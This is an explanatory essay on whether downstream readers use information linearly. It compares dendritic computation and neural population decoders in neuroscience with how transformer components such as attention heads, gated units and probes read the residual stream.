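Ju, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Spatiotemporal functional organization of excitatory synaptic inputs onto macaque V1 neurons*, recorded what the inputs respond to. They used a fluorescent protein that lights up when glutamate arrives, and imaged 1,818 sites on 23 neurons in awake monkeys looking at gratings and patches of colour. Nearby inputs had moderately similar preferences, but the similarity fell quickly with distance, by 63% over about 3.3 micrometres for orientation, 4.9 for position in the visual field and 5.6 for colour. At those rates, less than 3% of the extra similarity would remain at 20 micrometres. Most of the inputs that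 could interact with a given synapse would therefore be no more similar to it than inputs elsewhere on the neuron.

For some purposes, a branch may be more useful if its inputs have different preferences. A neuron that detects a red disc, for example, needs "red" and "round" inputs on the same branch. Ju and colleagues found orientation-selective and colour-selective inputs interspersed on the same dendrites. They also found that two inputs with similar orientation preferences were hardly more likely than other pairs to share a preference for position or spatial frequency. They suggest that this scatter lets a branch combine different features. However, a random arrangement would also put different features on the same branch. To show that a neuron reads a particular combination, researchers would have to find that the inputs for that combination share branches more often than chance predicts.

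Results from other studies are mixed. Ju and colleagues note that both clustered and highly scattered inputs are common. According to the review *Heterosynaptic Plasticity and the Experience-Dependent Refinement of Developing Neuronal Circuits*, the degree of clustering varies with species, brain area, layer, cell type and age. In V1, clustering by orientation appears specifically in species whose cortex has orientation columns, which mice lack. But mouse neurons can have other kinds of cluster. *Clustered synapses develop in distinct dendritic domains in visual cortex* describes groups of neighbouring synapses that are already present before the animals open their eyes, so vision can't be necessary for them to start forming.

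Large wiring maps may eventually show how common each arrangement is. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* compares the connections of excitatory neurons with their responses to natural videos, and reports that neurons with similar responses tend to connect, both within and between visual areas. This rule doesn't specify which of a neuron's synapses share a branch, although a neuron whose inputs are all fairly similar will have some correlated inputs on every branch by chance.

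### Learning with synapses in random places

A neuron may not need to move its synapses if it can change their strength. When many neurons carry each feature, random wiring gives most branches a few synapses for each feature. The neuron can then strengthen the "red" and "round" synapses on one branch and weaken them on others, which has much the same effect as moving them.

To learn to use its dendritic nonlinearities, a neuron has to change the right synapses. Bicknell and Häusser (2021), in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, started from a detailed model of a layer 2/3 neuron from mouse visual cortex, with 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses placed at random. They calculated how much a small change in each synapse's strength would have changed the voltage at the soma just before a spike. In principle, this depends on activity throughout the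 dendritic tree, but two quantities available at the synapse predicted about 90% of the variance: how long before the output spike the synapse was active, and the local voltage when the spike occurred. The local voltage helps because it depends on the activity of neighbouring synapses.

Their rule changes each weight after every output spike by

Δw = −α · E · K(Δt, v)

where α is the learning rate, E is the recent average error on that input pattern, Δt is the time between the synapse's activation and the spike, v is the local voltage, and K is the estimated influence of the synapse. The error is positive when the neuron tends to fire for a pattern it should ignore, so synapses that helped cause the spike become weaker. It is negative when the neuron tends to miss a pattern it should fire for, and then the same synapses become stronger.

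The neuron had to fire for two combinations of shape and colour, such as a green triangle and an orange square, but not when the same shapes and colours were swapped. Bicknell and Häusser also trained a passive version, whose NMDA receptors did not respond to voltage, and a point version, with all synapses at the soma. They then tried a harder task with seven shapes, seven colours and random instructions for the 49 combinations:

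| Task | How inputs signal a feature | Active dendrites | Passive dendrites | Point neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | Steady firing rates | 81% | 78% | 53% |
| 7 × 7 | Steady firing rates | 73% | 72% | 62% |
| 7 × 7 | Bursts of about 50 milliseconds at set times | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| 7 × 7 | About one precisely timed spike per synapse | 70% | 71% | 72% |

With steady firing rates, both active and passive dendrites clearly helped, even though the synapses stayed in place. The point neuron was close to guessing on the smaller task, as we would expect from the proof for the red-disc function, whereas a weighted sum can partly implement random instructions. Training made the strong synapses for preferred combinations overlap on the same basal branches in the active neuron, but spread them apart in the passive neuron, whose branches saturate. When the researchers removed the local voltage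 from the learning rule, both dendritic neurons dropped to about 55% on the smaller task.

The active and passive neurons scored similarly, which suggests that dendritic spikes are not essential for this kind of readout. But the active neuron coped better with noisy input. Unlike the passive neuron, it could also learn the task when the researchers arranged the connections to prevent the usual solution.

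With timed bursts, the advantage of dendrites almost disappeared, because a point neuron can fire at any moment, not just once per pattern. Suppose "red" and "round" each add 1 to the voltage at an early moment, "green" and "square" each add 1 at a later moment, and the threshold is 2. A red disc makes the neuron fire early and a green square makes it fire late. A red square adds 1 at each moment and never reaches the threshold. So a neuron that only adds can compute the red-disc function if its inputs have suitable timing. A linear decoder of spike counts over the whole period would miss the combination because it ignores timing, even though a point neuron could read it.

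The learning rule needs a supervisor that tracks the neuron's errors and raises the voltage at the soma for patterns that call for a spike. It is unclear what would do this in the cortex. In *Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities*, Khodadadi, Trpevski and colleagues (2025) propose a rule that relies on local calcium and a reward signal instead. Their rule is for neurons in the striatum, a region below the cortex, and can solve the same kind of problem.

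### Signs, missing connections and coarse weights

A fitted linear decoder also has freedoms that neurons lack, such as choosing the sign of each weight. Neurons can partly recover this freedom through inhibitory relay cells. In Jones and colleagues' model, each neuron could receive the same input through both excitatory and inhibitory synapses, and the neurons relied heavily on the inhibitory ones. Excitation and inhibition on a neuron's outer branches nearly cancelled for the classes it had to ignore, but cancelled less completely for the class it had to detect.

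A linear decoder also has access to every recorded neuron. If a downstream neuron receives input from only a random 12% of an area's neurons, and those neurons carry independent information, its discriminability d′ is √0.12, or about 35%, of what the whole area would allow. A d′ of 4, which corresponds to 98% correct in a choice between two equally likely stimuli, would fall to 1.4, or 76% correct. The loss would be smaller if the neurons shared much of their noise, because the remaining 88% would then add less. Learning could also reduce the loss by helping the neuron keep its most informative connections.

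Dendrites may help most when connections are scarce. In *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026) trained model neurons to classify small colour photographs. In small populations with few synapses per neuron, neurons with dendrites did better than point neurons, which received the same number of synapses at the soma. The benefit shrank as the population grew. With 64 neurons and 1,200 synapses each, the benefit was small when inhibition subtracted from excitation and not clearly present when inhibition divided excitation. Dendritic neurons may therefore read much more than point neurons individually, but only slightly more in large groups.

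Dendrites can also help a neuron compute a linearly separable function when a linear decoder would need very precise weights. Suppose a neuron should fire when one key input is active together with at least one of 100 others. A linear decoder can do this with a weight of 100 for the key input, weights of 1 for the others and a threshold of 100.5, but the key weight can be off by only about half a percent before the decoder makes errors. Other choices of weights have the same problem. The 100 other inputs must stay below the threshold when they are all active, so the threshold is more than 100 times the smallest weight. The key input and the weakest of the others must reach the threshold together, so the key weight is more than 99 times the smallest.

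Cazé and Stimberg (2021), in *Neurons with dendrites can perform linearly separable computations*, show that a neuron with two branches that each saturate at one active input can do the same job with equal weights. The 100 inputs share one branch, the key input is alone on the other, and the soma fires when both branches respond. They tested this in a simulated neuron with two passive dendrites, in which every synapse had the same effect on the soma when active alone. Synapses with a total conductance of 100 nanosiemens on one dendrite raised the soma to −54 millivolts. A tenth of that conductance, split between the two dendrites, raised it further, to −52.5 millivolts.

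It is uncertain how precise real synapses are. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that the sizes of synapses between layer 2/3 cells in mouse visual cortex fit the sum of a two-valued variable and a continuously varying one. If size reflects strength, these synapses have more than two strengths, but much of the continuous variation could be noise rather than stored information. To test whether a neuron could use a fitted decoder, one can round the decoder's weights to a few levels and measure how much accuracy it loses. If it loses a lot, the neuron might still decode accurately with the help of its dendrites.

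### Comparing decoders on the same population

Running linear and nonlinear decoders on the same recordings is a direct way to look for information that linear decoders miss. Fatih Dinc and colleagues did this in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, using earlier recordings from up to eight regions of the mouse cortex. The mice saw one of two stimuli and, after a short delay, had to lick a spout or refrain from licking. The datasets averaged about 3,600 neurons and 1,300 correct trials each. The decoders had to classify each trial as one of the two types. Two decoders were linear, and two could draw curved boundaries between the two types: a quadratic classifier and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

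The linear and nonlinear decoders performed almost equally well in every region and at every stage of the trial. When the researchers compressed the activity to three dimensions before decoding, the linear decoders were slightly better, probably because the nonlinear ones overfitted.

The quadratic classifier helps to explain the tie. For two types of trial with normally distributed activity x, the best decision depends on

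½ xᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)x + w·x + b

where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices, which describe how much each neuron's activity varies within each type of trial and how strongly pairs of neurons vary together. If the two matrices are equal, the quadratic term vanishes and a weighted sum is the best possible decoder. Dinc and colleagues cite an earlier study of visual cortex in which the matrices were indeed approximately equal.

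But the way they compressed the data favoured this outcome. They had to compress it somehow, because a quadratic decoder of 3,600 neurons would have about 6.5 million coefficients for squares and products, far too many to fit with 1,300 trials. They used partial least squares, which keeps the weighted sums of activity that vary most closely with the type of trial. If the type of trial were the XOR of two neurons' activity, neither neuron on its own would vary with it, and the compression could discard both before the nonlinear decoders were applied.

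Trial type is also an easy variable to decode. It is linked to both what the mouse saw and what the mouse did, and Dinc and colleagues chose it because many regions probably share it. They acknowledge that decoding information from a region doesn't show that the region sends that information to others.

Even exactly equal accuracy from linear and nonlinear decoders would be evidence about an area's format for a variable, but little evidence that downstream neurons read it linearly. If the format is linear, both decoders can read the variable, and so can both a point neuron and a neuron with active dendrites. Neurons can also reach similar accuracy in different ways. In some of Safaai and colleagues' comparisons, neurons with divisive and subtractive inhibition classified images about equally well, but those with divisive inhibition depended more on signals from their outer branches.

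### When squaring the responses helps

A linear decoder performs poorly when a stimulus changes how much neurons' activity varies but not its average. Suppose each neuron's activity is normally distributed around the same average, with a variance of 1 for one stimulus and 4 for another. The best threshold on a single neuron's activity identifies the stimulus correctly 58% of the time, because it detects only unusually high values. If the neurons vary independently, adding more of them doesn't help, since any weighted sum of their activities has the same fourfold difference in variance. Squaring each neuron's deviation from the average before summing also detects unusually low values, which raises accuracy to 66% with one neuron and about 98% with 20.

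Shamir and Sompolinsky (2004), in *Nonlinear population codes*, studied this situation theoretically in populations whose neurons also share strong noise. They found that the information in the variances grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and that linear readouts can't extract it. Their alternative readout first removes the shared noise, then squares the results and adds them up. They argue that biologically plausible neurons could do this. Their earlier paper, *Correlation Codes in Neuronal Populations*, reached a similar result for information in second-order statistics, which include the correlations between neurons.

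Information can't keep growing like this in a real cortex. Yang and colleagues object that theories of this kind treat a large cortical population in isolation from the smaller sensory population that supplies its input. Cortex can't add information about a stimulus beyond what that input contains, so additional neurons eventually carry only information that others already carry. A quadratic readout may still be needed to extract the information, but the possible gain is limited.

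Their recordings from monkeys provide a real example. On each trial, the monkey saw a grating and judged whether its orientation came from a narrow or a wide range around the same average. A grating tilted far to the left and one tilted far to the right both point to the wide range. A weighted sum of V1 responses that rises as the grating tilts to the right can be negative for the first and positive for the second, but its square is large for both. V1 responses carried some linear information about which range was correct, but their squares and products carried more.

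The monkeys' choices followed this extra information, roughly as the test for optimal decoding predicts. The predicted and measured links to the choices had correlations of 0.65 in one monkey and 0.83 in the other for squares of single responses, and 0.53 and 0.72 for products of two neurons' responses. Shuffling the data to remove the correlations caused by variation in the stimulus reduced all four figures to 0.11 or below. Removing the neurons' internal noise correlations instead left the relationship intact. The nonlinear code therefore came from the changing orientation of the gratings.

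A single neuron with active dendrites could read some quadratic information of this kind. If each branch squared the weighted sum of its inputs, the soma would receive the sum of these squares. But a quadratic decoder of 1,000 neurons has 500,500 coefficients for squares and products, and a neuron with 10,000 synapses has only 10,000 weights to approximate them. The neuron could learn quadratic features that depend on a few groups of inputs, but not arbitrary ones.

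Point neurons could also do the monkeys' task. One neuron could respond in proportion to how far the grating tilts left, another in proportion to how far it tilts right, and a third could add their responses and fire when the total is large. An ordinary hidden layer could therefore have extracted the quadratic information without active dendrites.

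## The same argument applied to the residual stream of a transformer

Physiologists have difficulty determining what a downstream neuron can read, partly because they can't yet trace all of its inputs or measure how its dendrites combine them. Transformers are easier to study in this respect because researchers can look up every weight and write down exactly what each part of the network computes.

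A transformer divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. Each part computes a vector from the stream and adds it back. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

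Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as having a "deeply linear structure", because every layer begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix and ends by adding something to it. A year later, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave a reason to expect that networks store features as directions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as whether the text is a question. If feature i has value fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the stream is

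x = Σ fᵢdᵢ

and a unit with weights w receives w·x = Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ). If w lines up with one feature's direction and is at right angles to all the others, the unit receives that feature alone and can respond to it in one step. A feature in some nonlinear format would take more than one step. Elhage and colleagues accepted that a network could use such formats over several layers, but their intuition was that this would be inefficient.

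The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that features are directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

As in neuroscience, the argument can claim either that a linear format is enough for a network to use information in one step, or that it is necessary. Only the second, stronger claim explains why a network should avoid other formats, and whether it holds depends on what a transformer can compute in one step.

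### Writing along a direction and reading along one

Even the modest claim needs some care, because writing features linearly, so that the stream is a sum of fixed vectors as above, is not equivalent to being able to recover each feature with a weighted sum. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes between the two, which researchers have often treated as equivalent.

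Suppose the stream is a single number, and three features add 1, 2 and 3 to it when active. Only one is active at a time. The network writes all three linearly, and the number always shows which one is active. But no choice of weight and threshold can detect the feature that adds 2, because a unit that fires at 2 but not at 1 will also fire at 3.

The best direction for reading a feature can also differ from the direction in which the network wrote it. If "cat" adds (1, 0) to the stream and "happy" adds (1, 1), the weights (1, −1) recover "cat" perfectly and (0, 1) recover "happy". A readout picks up little of the other features when its weights are nearly at right angles to the vectors that write them.

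Garg and colleagues also worked out how many dimensions a stream needs to hold m features if at most k are active at once. With the best nonlinear decoder, a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. With linear decoders, the number must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k). Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding but nearly quadruples them for linear decoding. Adding a bias and an activation function to the linear decoder hardly reduces the number of dimensions needed.

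A network that keeps everything linearly readable therefore needs more dimensions than one that can use a nonlinear decoder. This doesn't show that networks should give up linear readability, because the nonlinear decoder in the theorem solves an optimisation problem for each input, which is hard for one layer to do.

Some researchers have since defined linear representations without requiring that features be linearly readable. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah calls a representation linear if features combine by addition and scaling a feature corresponds to changing its intensity. He considered also requiring that a linear function be able to nearly recover each feature, but wasn't confident that this belonged in the definition. Without that requirement, a representation could be linear even if a linear readout couldn't recover its features.

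### Normalisation

The weight matrices don't receive the stream directly. Liu (2026), in *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU*, sets out the arrangement in a common type of transformer, where the network first applies

x̂ = γ ⊙ x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Here mean(x²) is the average of the squared entries of x, γ is a learned scale for each entry, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from ε, the denominator is proportional to the length of x. Doubling x therefore leaves x̂ almost unchanged, whereas the output of a linear function would double.

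"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021) treats normalization as a minor complication. We can fold the learned gain γ into the next weight matrix, which leaves only one scale factor for each token. This factor is always positive, so it can't change the sign of a weighted sum, but it can change whether the sum crosses a threshold other than zero.

For example, let the stream be (x₁, x₂, ½), where x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, and take the weighted sum x₁ + x₂ + 1. Dividing by the stream's length gives 2 when neither feature is active, about 1.79 when one is, and 2 when both are. A unit that fires when the result is below 1.9 computes XOR. The unit uses only a weighted sum and a threshold, but the normalisation makes the result a nonlinear function of the stream.

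This matters little in practice if the two features make up a small part of the stream. If the rest of the stream had a squared length of 100 instead of ¼, the gap between one active feature and two would shrink from about 0.2 to less than 0.001, even after adjusting the constant in the sum. So for most purposes, the matrices do receive linear reads of the stream, up to a common scale.

### Attention

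An attention head is one of several parallel units in the attention part of a layer. It applies three matrices to the normalised stream x̂ⱼ of each token j, producing a query, a key and a value:

qⱼ = W_Q x̂ⱼ,  kⱼ = W_K x̂ⱼ,  vⱼ = W_V x̂ⱼ

All three are linear in x̂ⱼ. To decide how much token i should take from token j, the head computes a score

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d_h

where d_h is the length of the query. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

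Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

and the head adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O vⱼ to the stream of token i, where W_O is an output matrix.

If the attention weights are fixed, an attention head's output is linear in the values, so the head can copy information from one token to another without changing its format. If it copies two features a and b, it also copies the information about whether they agree, even though no weighted sum of a and b can extract that. The network therefore doesn't need to make the agreement explicit before a head like this reads the features.

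The attention score is different because it multiplies two linear reads. Suppose the current token has a feature a and an earlier token has a feature b, each equal to 1 or −1. A head whose query contains a and whose key contains b can produce the score ab, which is 1 if the features agree and −1 if they don't. No weighted sum of the two tokens' residual streams can compute this product. If larger weights scale the scores to 2 and −2, and only one of two earlier tokens matches, the head gives that token 98% of its attention.

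If a and b are both at the current token, the head can still multiply them when the token attends to itself, because the query and the key come from the same stream and the score can again be ab. It can't do this in the scores for other tokens, because for a given key from another token, the score is only a weighted sum of the current token's normalised stream. *Beyond Linearity in Attention Projections* (2026) describes this as a bottleneck. An earlier feedforward part has to compute any nonlinear combination of features that the query needs, because the path from the stream to the softmax is linear. The paper proposes nonlinear queries instead.

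But the softmax can overcome this limit. Suppose three earlier tokens receive the scores 2(a + b), 2 and −2(a + b). When a and b disagree, the scores are 0, 2 and 0, and the middle token gets 79% of the attention. When they agree, one of the other tokens scores 4 and the middle token's share falls to 12%. The head's output can therefore indicate whether two features at the same token agree, even though each score is linear in them. This works only if the text contains three earlier tokens with suitable keys.

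### One gated unit and exclusive-or

In older transformers, a feedforward unit takes one weighted sum of the normalised residual stream and applies a nonlinear function to it. With ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, the unit is a point neuron with a graded output and can't compute XOR.

Another common curve, GELU, dips below zero for moderately negative totals. It multiplies the total z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, which gives 0 at z = 0, −0.16 at z = −1 and −0.05 at z = −2. If two on-or-off features each have a weight of −1, the output is lowest when exactly one is active, and a later unit could recover XOR by responding to outputs below −0.1. The proof for point neurons doesn't apply to a GELU unit because its output doesn't always rise with its total. The same is true of the human dendrites whose response shrinks with stronger input. However,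 the GELU signal is weak because the dip is shallow.

Most recent language models use gated units instead. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted version is SwiGLU, which Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral use. Each unit has two sets of reading weights and computes

h = swish(w_gate·x̂) · (w_in·x̂), where swish(z) = z/(1 + e^−z)

The network then adds h times an output vector to the stream. Suppose the gate reads feature a and the other weights read feature b, and both features are 1 or −1:

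| a | b | swish(a) | Output h | Do the features agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 1 | −1 | 0.73 | −0.73 | No |
| −1 | 1 | −0.27 | −0.27 | No |
| −1 | −1 | −0.27 | 0.27 | Yes |

The output is positive when the features agree and negative when they disagree, so a single unit computes an XOR-type function. This result depends on the small negative values of swish. A ReLU in the gate would give 0 in both rows where a is −1. Stronger gate signals make the unit less reliable, because swish(−4) is only −0.07 and a little noise could flip the sign.

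Two gated units can do better. Since swish(z) − swish(−z) = z, a pair of units with opposite gates gives

swish(a)·b − swish(−a)·b = ab

for any values of a and b. The product is exact, and the network can write it along a direction of its own for later layers to read.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) studies a simpler version whose gate has no activation function. Each output is a sum of products of pairs of stream entries, xᵀBx, and the matrix B shows which pairs interact. If a and b were two entries of the stream, B for the unit that multiplies them would have ½ in the two positions for that pair and 0 everywhere else. A quadratic decoder of neural recordings is the same kind of function, but here the coefficients can be read from the weights.

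Liu trained a 300-million-parameter model and limited extreme values in part of its residual stream. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how prone a quantity is to extreme values, fell from 35.9 to 2.85 in the inputs to the query, key and value matrices. It barely changed in the products inside the gated units, going from 1,921 to 1,860. These products differ from linear reads in that two moderately large reads can have an extreme product. The result comes from one small model and a single training run, but the mechanism follows from the formula.

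### What trained gated units read

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined the weights of 12 language models. They found that the two sets of reading weights were nearly at right angles in most units, and concluded that these units respond to two directions in the residual stream instead of one.

This is weaker evidence for XOR-like computation than it may seem, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Training may not have separated them at all. Gerstner and Schütze also found many units in which both sets of weights seemed to check for the same concept, which they call double checking. With weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, a unit responds strongly and positively only when both input entries are well above zero. Such a unit works much more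 like AND than XOR, and probably serves to detect one concept more precisely.

They did find a case in which the negative part of swish mattered, in a unit of OLMo-7B that affects the prediction of "again". After words such as "once", where "again" is plausible, the unit's gate read was slightly below zero and its other read was positive. The resulting negative output made "again" more likely, whereas a ReLU gate would have made the output zero. Gerstner and Schütze say that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown before that these negative values can play a crucial role. They chose the unit because it looked easy to interpret, so it doesn't show how common the mechanism is.

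### Does a layer read linearly?

Interpretability researchers call a decoder trained on a network's activity a probe. In *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021), Anna Ivanova, John Hewitt and Noga Zaslavsky questioned the usual reason for making probes linear. They wrote that a linear readout is often a reasonable approximation of what later stages can use, but that most transformations between layers are nonlinear, so a linear probe doesn't imitate them faithfully. They made the same point about nonlinear dendrites in the brain.

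A defender of linear probes can reply that each layer still begins with a linear map. Each unit receives only one or two weighted sums of the stream, however nonlinear the rest of the layer is, so a feature that no weighted sum isolates can't drive a unit by itself. The point about queries in *Beyond Linearity in Attention Projections* supports this reply.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* rejects it, arguing that a function that begins with a linear transformation "is no more linear for it". Any function can begin with a linear map, because multiplying the input by the identity matrix changes nothing. A linear first step limits what a component can compute from the stream only if the step discards information or the component can do little further computation. An attention head discards information, since it often projects the whole stream to 64 or 128 numbers. A feedforward layer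 typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions, so its first matrix need not discard any information.

The same page also questions the importance of the stream's additivity. The stream's final value is the sum of everything the layers have added, but adding a vector v halfway through doesn't simply change that value by v, because every later layer receives a different input and its output may change nonlinearly. Researchers do often change a model's behaviour in predictable ways by adding vectors to the stream. The page accepts these results but argues that they need their own evidence, because the architecture doesn't guarantee them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) likewise see no reason in advance to expect networks that compute nonlinear functions to encode information linearly.

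*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that, in practice, a linear map can replace the feedforward computation in 70% of the layers of GPT-2 Medium with less than a 3% increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For 40% of individual feedforward computations, the replacement made no measurable difference. A linear probe may therefore approximate many of these layers better than we would expect from their formulas.

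But an average over all tokens can hide rare computations, just as a high share of explained variance can hide them in a neuron. The paper found that most computations are nearly linear, while a minority are far from linear. GPT-2 is also an old model with ungated units, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

### Choosing the reader

The two sides of this dispute partly have different readers in mind. If the reader is a row of a weight matrix, it is linear in the normalised stream, and a linear probe imitates it exactly. If the reader is a gated unit or a whole layer, it isn't. The brain raises the same problem:

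| Reader in a transformer | Rough counterpart in the brain | Can it tell whether a and b agree? |
|---|---|---|
| One row of a weight matrix | A dendrite that only adds its inputs | No, apart from the small effect of normalisation |
| One gated unit | A neuron with active dendrites, perhaps with help from inhibitory cells | Yes |
| A whole feedforward part | Many neurons in the next area, together with the cells that receive their output | Yes, and it can compute much more complicated functions |
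| All the remaining layers | Everything between the recorded area and behaviour | Yes, with still fewer limits |

Larger readers leave less information implicit. A feedforward part with n ReLU units, for example, can compute whether an odd number of n on-or-off features is active, if a later weighted sum combines the units' outputs. With thousands of units, it could do this for thousands of features, although it would then have no units left for anything else. If we set no limit on the reader at all, nearly everything counts as explicit, as it did for an unrestricted decoder of the retina. (Sutter and colleagues prove a related theorem about unrestricted alignment maps.)

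In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue that a probe meant to measure how much information a component could extract should have exactly the same form as that component. This is like building a decoder to match a particular neuron, but it is much easier to apply in a transformer because the component's form is known.

They tested the proposal on attention heads, with the task of recovering a sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. They froze three language models, BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, and trained new query and key matrices to give high attention weights to the right links. They then measured how many bits of usable information about the tree this probe could extract, and used a deep network to estimate the total available.

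For English, the total was about 31.2 bits per sentence. The probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT's best layer, 27.7 from ALBERT's and 25.5 from RoBERTa's. Forcing the query and key matrices to be the same, as in a common earlier kind of probe, reduced the best result to 23 bits. A probe that doesn't match the reader can therefore substantially underestimate the information available.

The probe may slightly overstate what a head could do, because it combined the attention weights into a probability for the whole tree, a step a real head doesn't take. The result also concerns only what a head could extract with newly trained weights. The researchers found that none of BERT's own heads produced weights that closely resembled a syntax tree. Several heads may each extract part of the tree, or the model may use the information in some other way or not at all.

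### How far the comparison with neurons goes

The first linear step, a disputed approximation in neurons, is exact in a transformer. A row of a weight matrix adds its inputs without sublinear or supralinear summation, so an input's effect on the total doesn't depend on which other inputs are active, apart from normalisation.

Several objections to linear decoders in neuroscience also don't apply to the residual stream. Weights can have either sign, so Dale's law isn't a constraint, and each row of a weight matrix can draw on the whole stream, so no connections are missing. A later unit could in principle have any weight vector that a linear probe finds. Researchers can compare the probe's weights with those of later layers to see whether any unit reads that direction, which physiologists can't yet do for a cortical neuron.

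The nonlinearity is also easier to identify in these models than in a neuron. It is uncertain whether a human neuron uses its dendrites to compute XOR, but a gated unit with suitable weights computes an XOR-type function. The strict readout argument, that only linear features are usable in one step, is therefore false for these models if a step includes a whole unit.

A weaker form of the argument still holds. If the network has already stored the product ab along a direction, a single gated unit can multiply it by a third feature c, whereas a network that has stored only a, b and c generally needs more units or another layer to compute abc. Storing a feature linearly reduces later computation, so training may favour it when many later units need that feature. There may be little reason to compute the feature in advance when only one unit needs it.

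### The last layer

The argument for linear reading is strongest at the end of the network, where only a weight matrix and a softmax remain. There the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is

log(p(y)/p(y′)) = (u_y − u_y′)·x̂

plus a constant if the model has biases, where u_y is the row of the final matrix for token y. Nothing but a weighted sum of the normalised stream can make one token more likely relative to another.

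*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) bases a defence of simple probes on this last step. Two models can give the same output for every input even if the final vector is x in one and Mx + c in the other, provided that M is an invertible matrix and the second model's output weights compensate for the change. A probe that detects a property of one model should have a counterpart of the same kind for the other. Linear probes pass this test, because a weighted sum of the entries of x is also a weighted sum of the entries of Mx + c, up to a constant. A probe that may use only a few entries can fail, because M may spread those entries across the whole vector. But quadratic probes also pass, because a quadratic function of x remains quadratic after the change. The test is a good reason to avoid probes that depend on arbitrary coordinates, but by itself it doesn't single out linear ones.

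Even the last layer can use an XOR that the stream holds only implicitly. If three possible next tokens have scores of 2(a + b), 2 and −2(a + b), the second token is most likely exactly when a and b disagree. This works because choosing among three tokens is nonlinear, even though comparing any two is linear. Attention can do the same with earlier tokens.

Lee and colleagues point out a further difficulty with explaining linear features by how the network reads them. The formal results that predict linear structure apply only to the last layer, yet researchers find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, where the components that read them include gated units and attention heads. One proposed explanation, close to the readout argument, is that networks tend to learn formats from which they can retrieve information easily, but Lee and colleagues call it largely speculative. They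 also stress that a successful linear probe shows only that a feature is present in a linear form. To show that the network uses the feature, researchers have to change it and check that the output changes as expected.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, treats the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law. The formulas for the readers support that position because they explain why linear features are convenient but also allow other formats. Only experiments on trained models can show which formats a network has learned.

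## Nonlinearly encoded features in trained networks

Researchers often cite networks that track a board game, days of the week, a list of symbols or the length of a line as having features that are not single directions. Such a feature may still be linear in a wider sense if it lies in a flat subspace of a few dimensions that holds nothing else. A successful probe doesn't show that later components use the feature, so each case also needs an experiment that changes the activity.

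### A board that depends on whose turn it is

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT-style model trained to produce legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The researchers used about 140,000 real games and millions of synthetic ones, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They trained 64 probes, one for each square, to tell from the model's activity whether the square was black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, which suggested that the model used a nonlinear code. In certain situations, the researchers could also influence the model's moves by editing the board position in its activity.

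A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that the code was linear after all. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Let m be 1 for the mover's own disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when mt = 1. Colour is therefore an XOR-type function of two linear features, which a probe with a hidden layer can compute but a linear probe can't. If only black's turns are included, colour equals m, so a linear probe can decode it.

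Simple vector arithmetic on the new variables was enough to control the model's moves accurately, so later components do use this code. Legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, so a code that marks those discs lets the same weights work on both players' turns. The first probes had extracted real information, but they had to be nonlinear because they were trained to predict each disc's colour.

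### Days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The search found features in which the days of the week are arranged in a circle, and others in which the months are.

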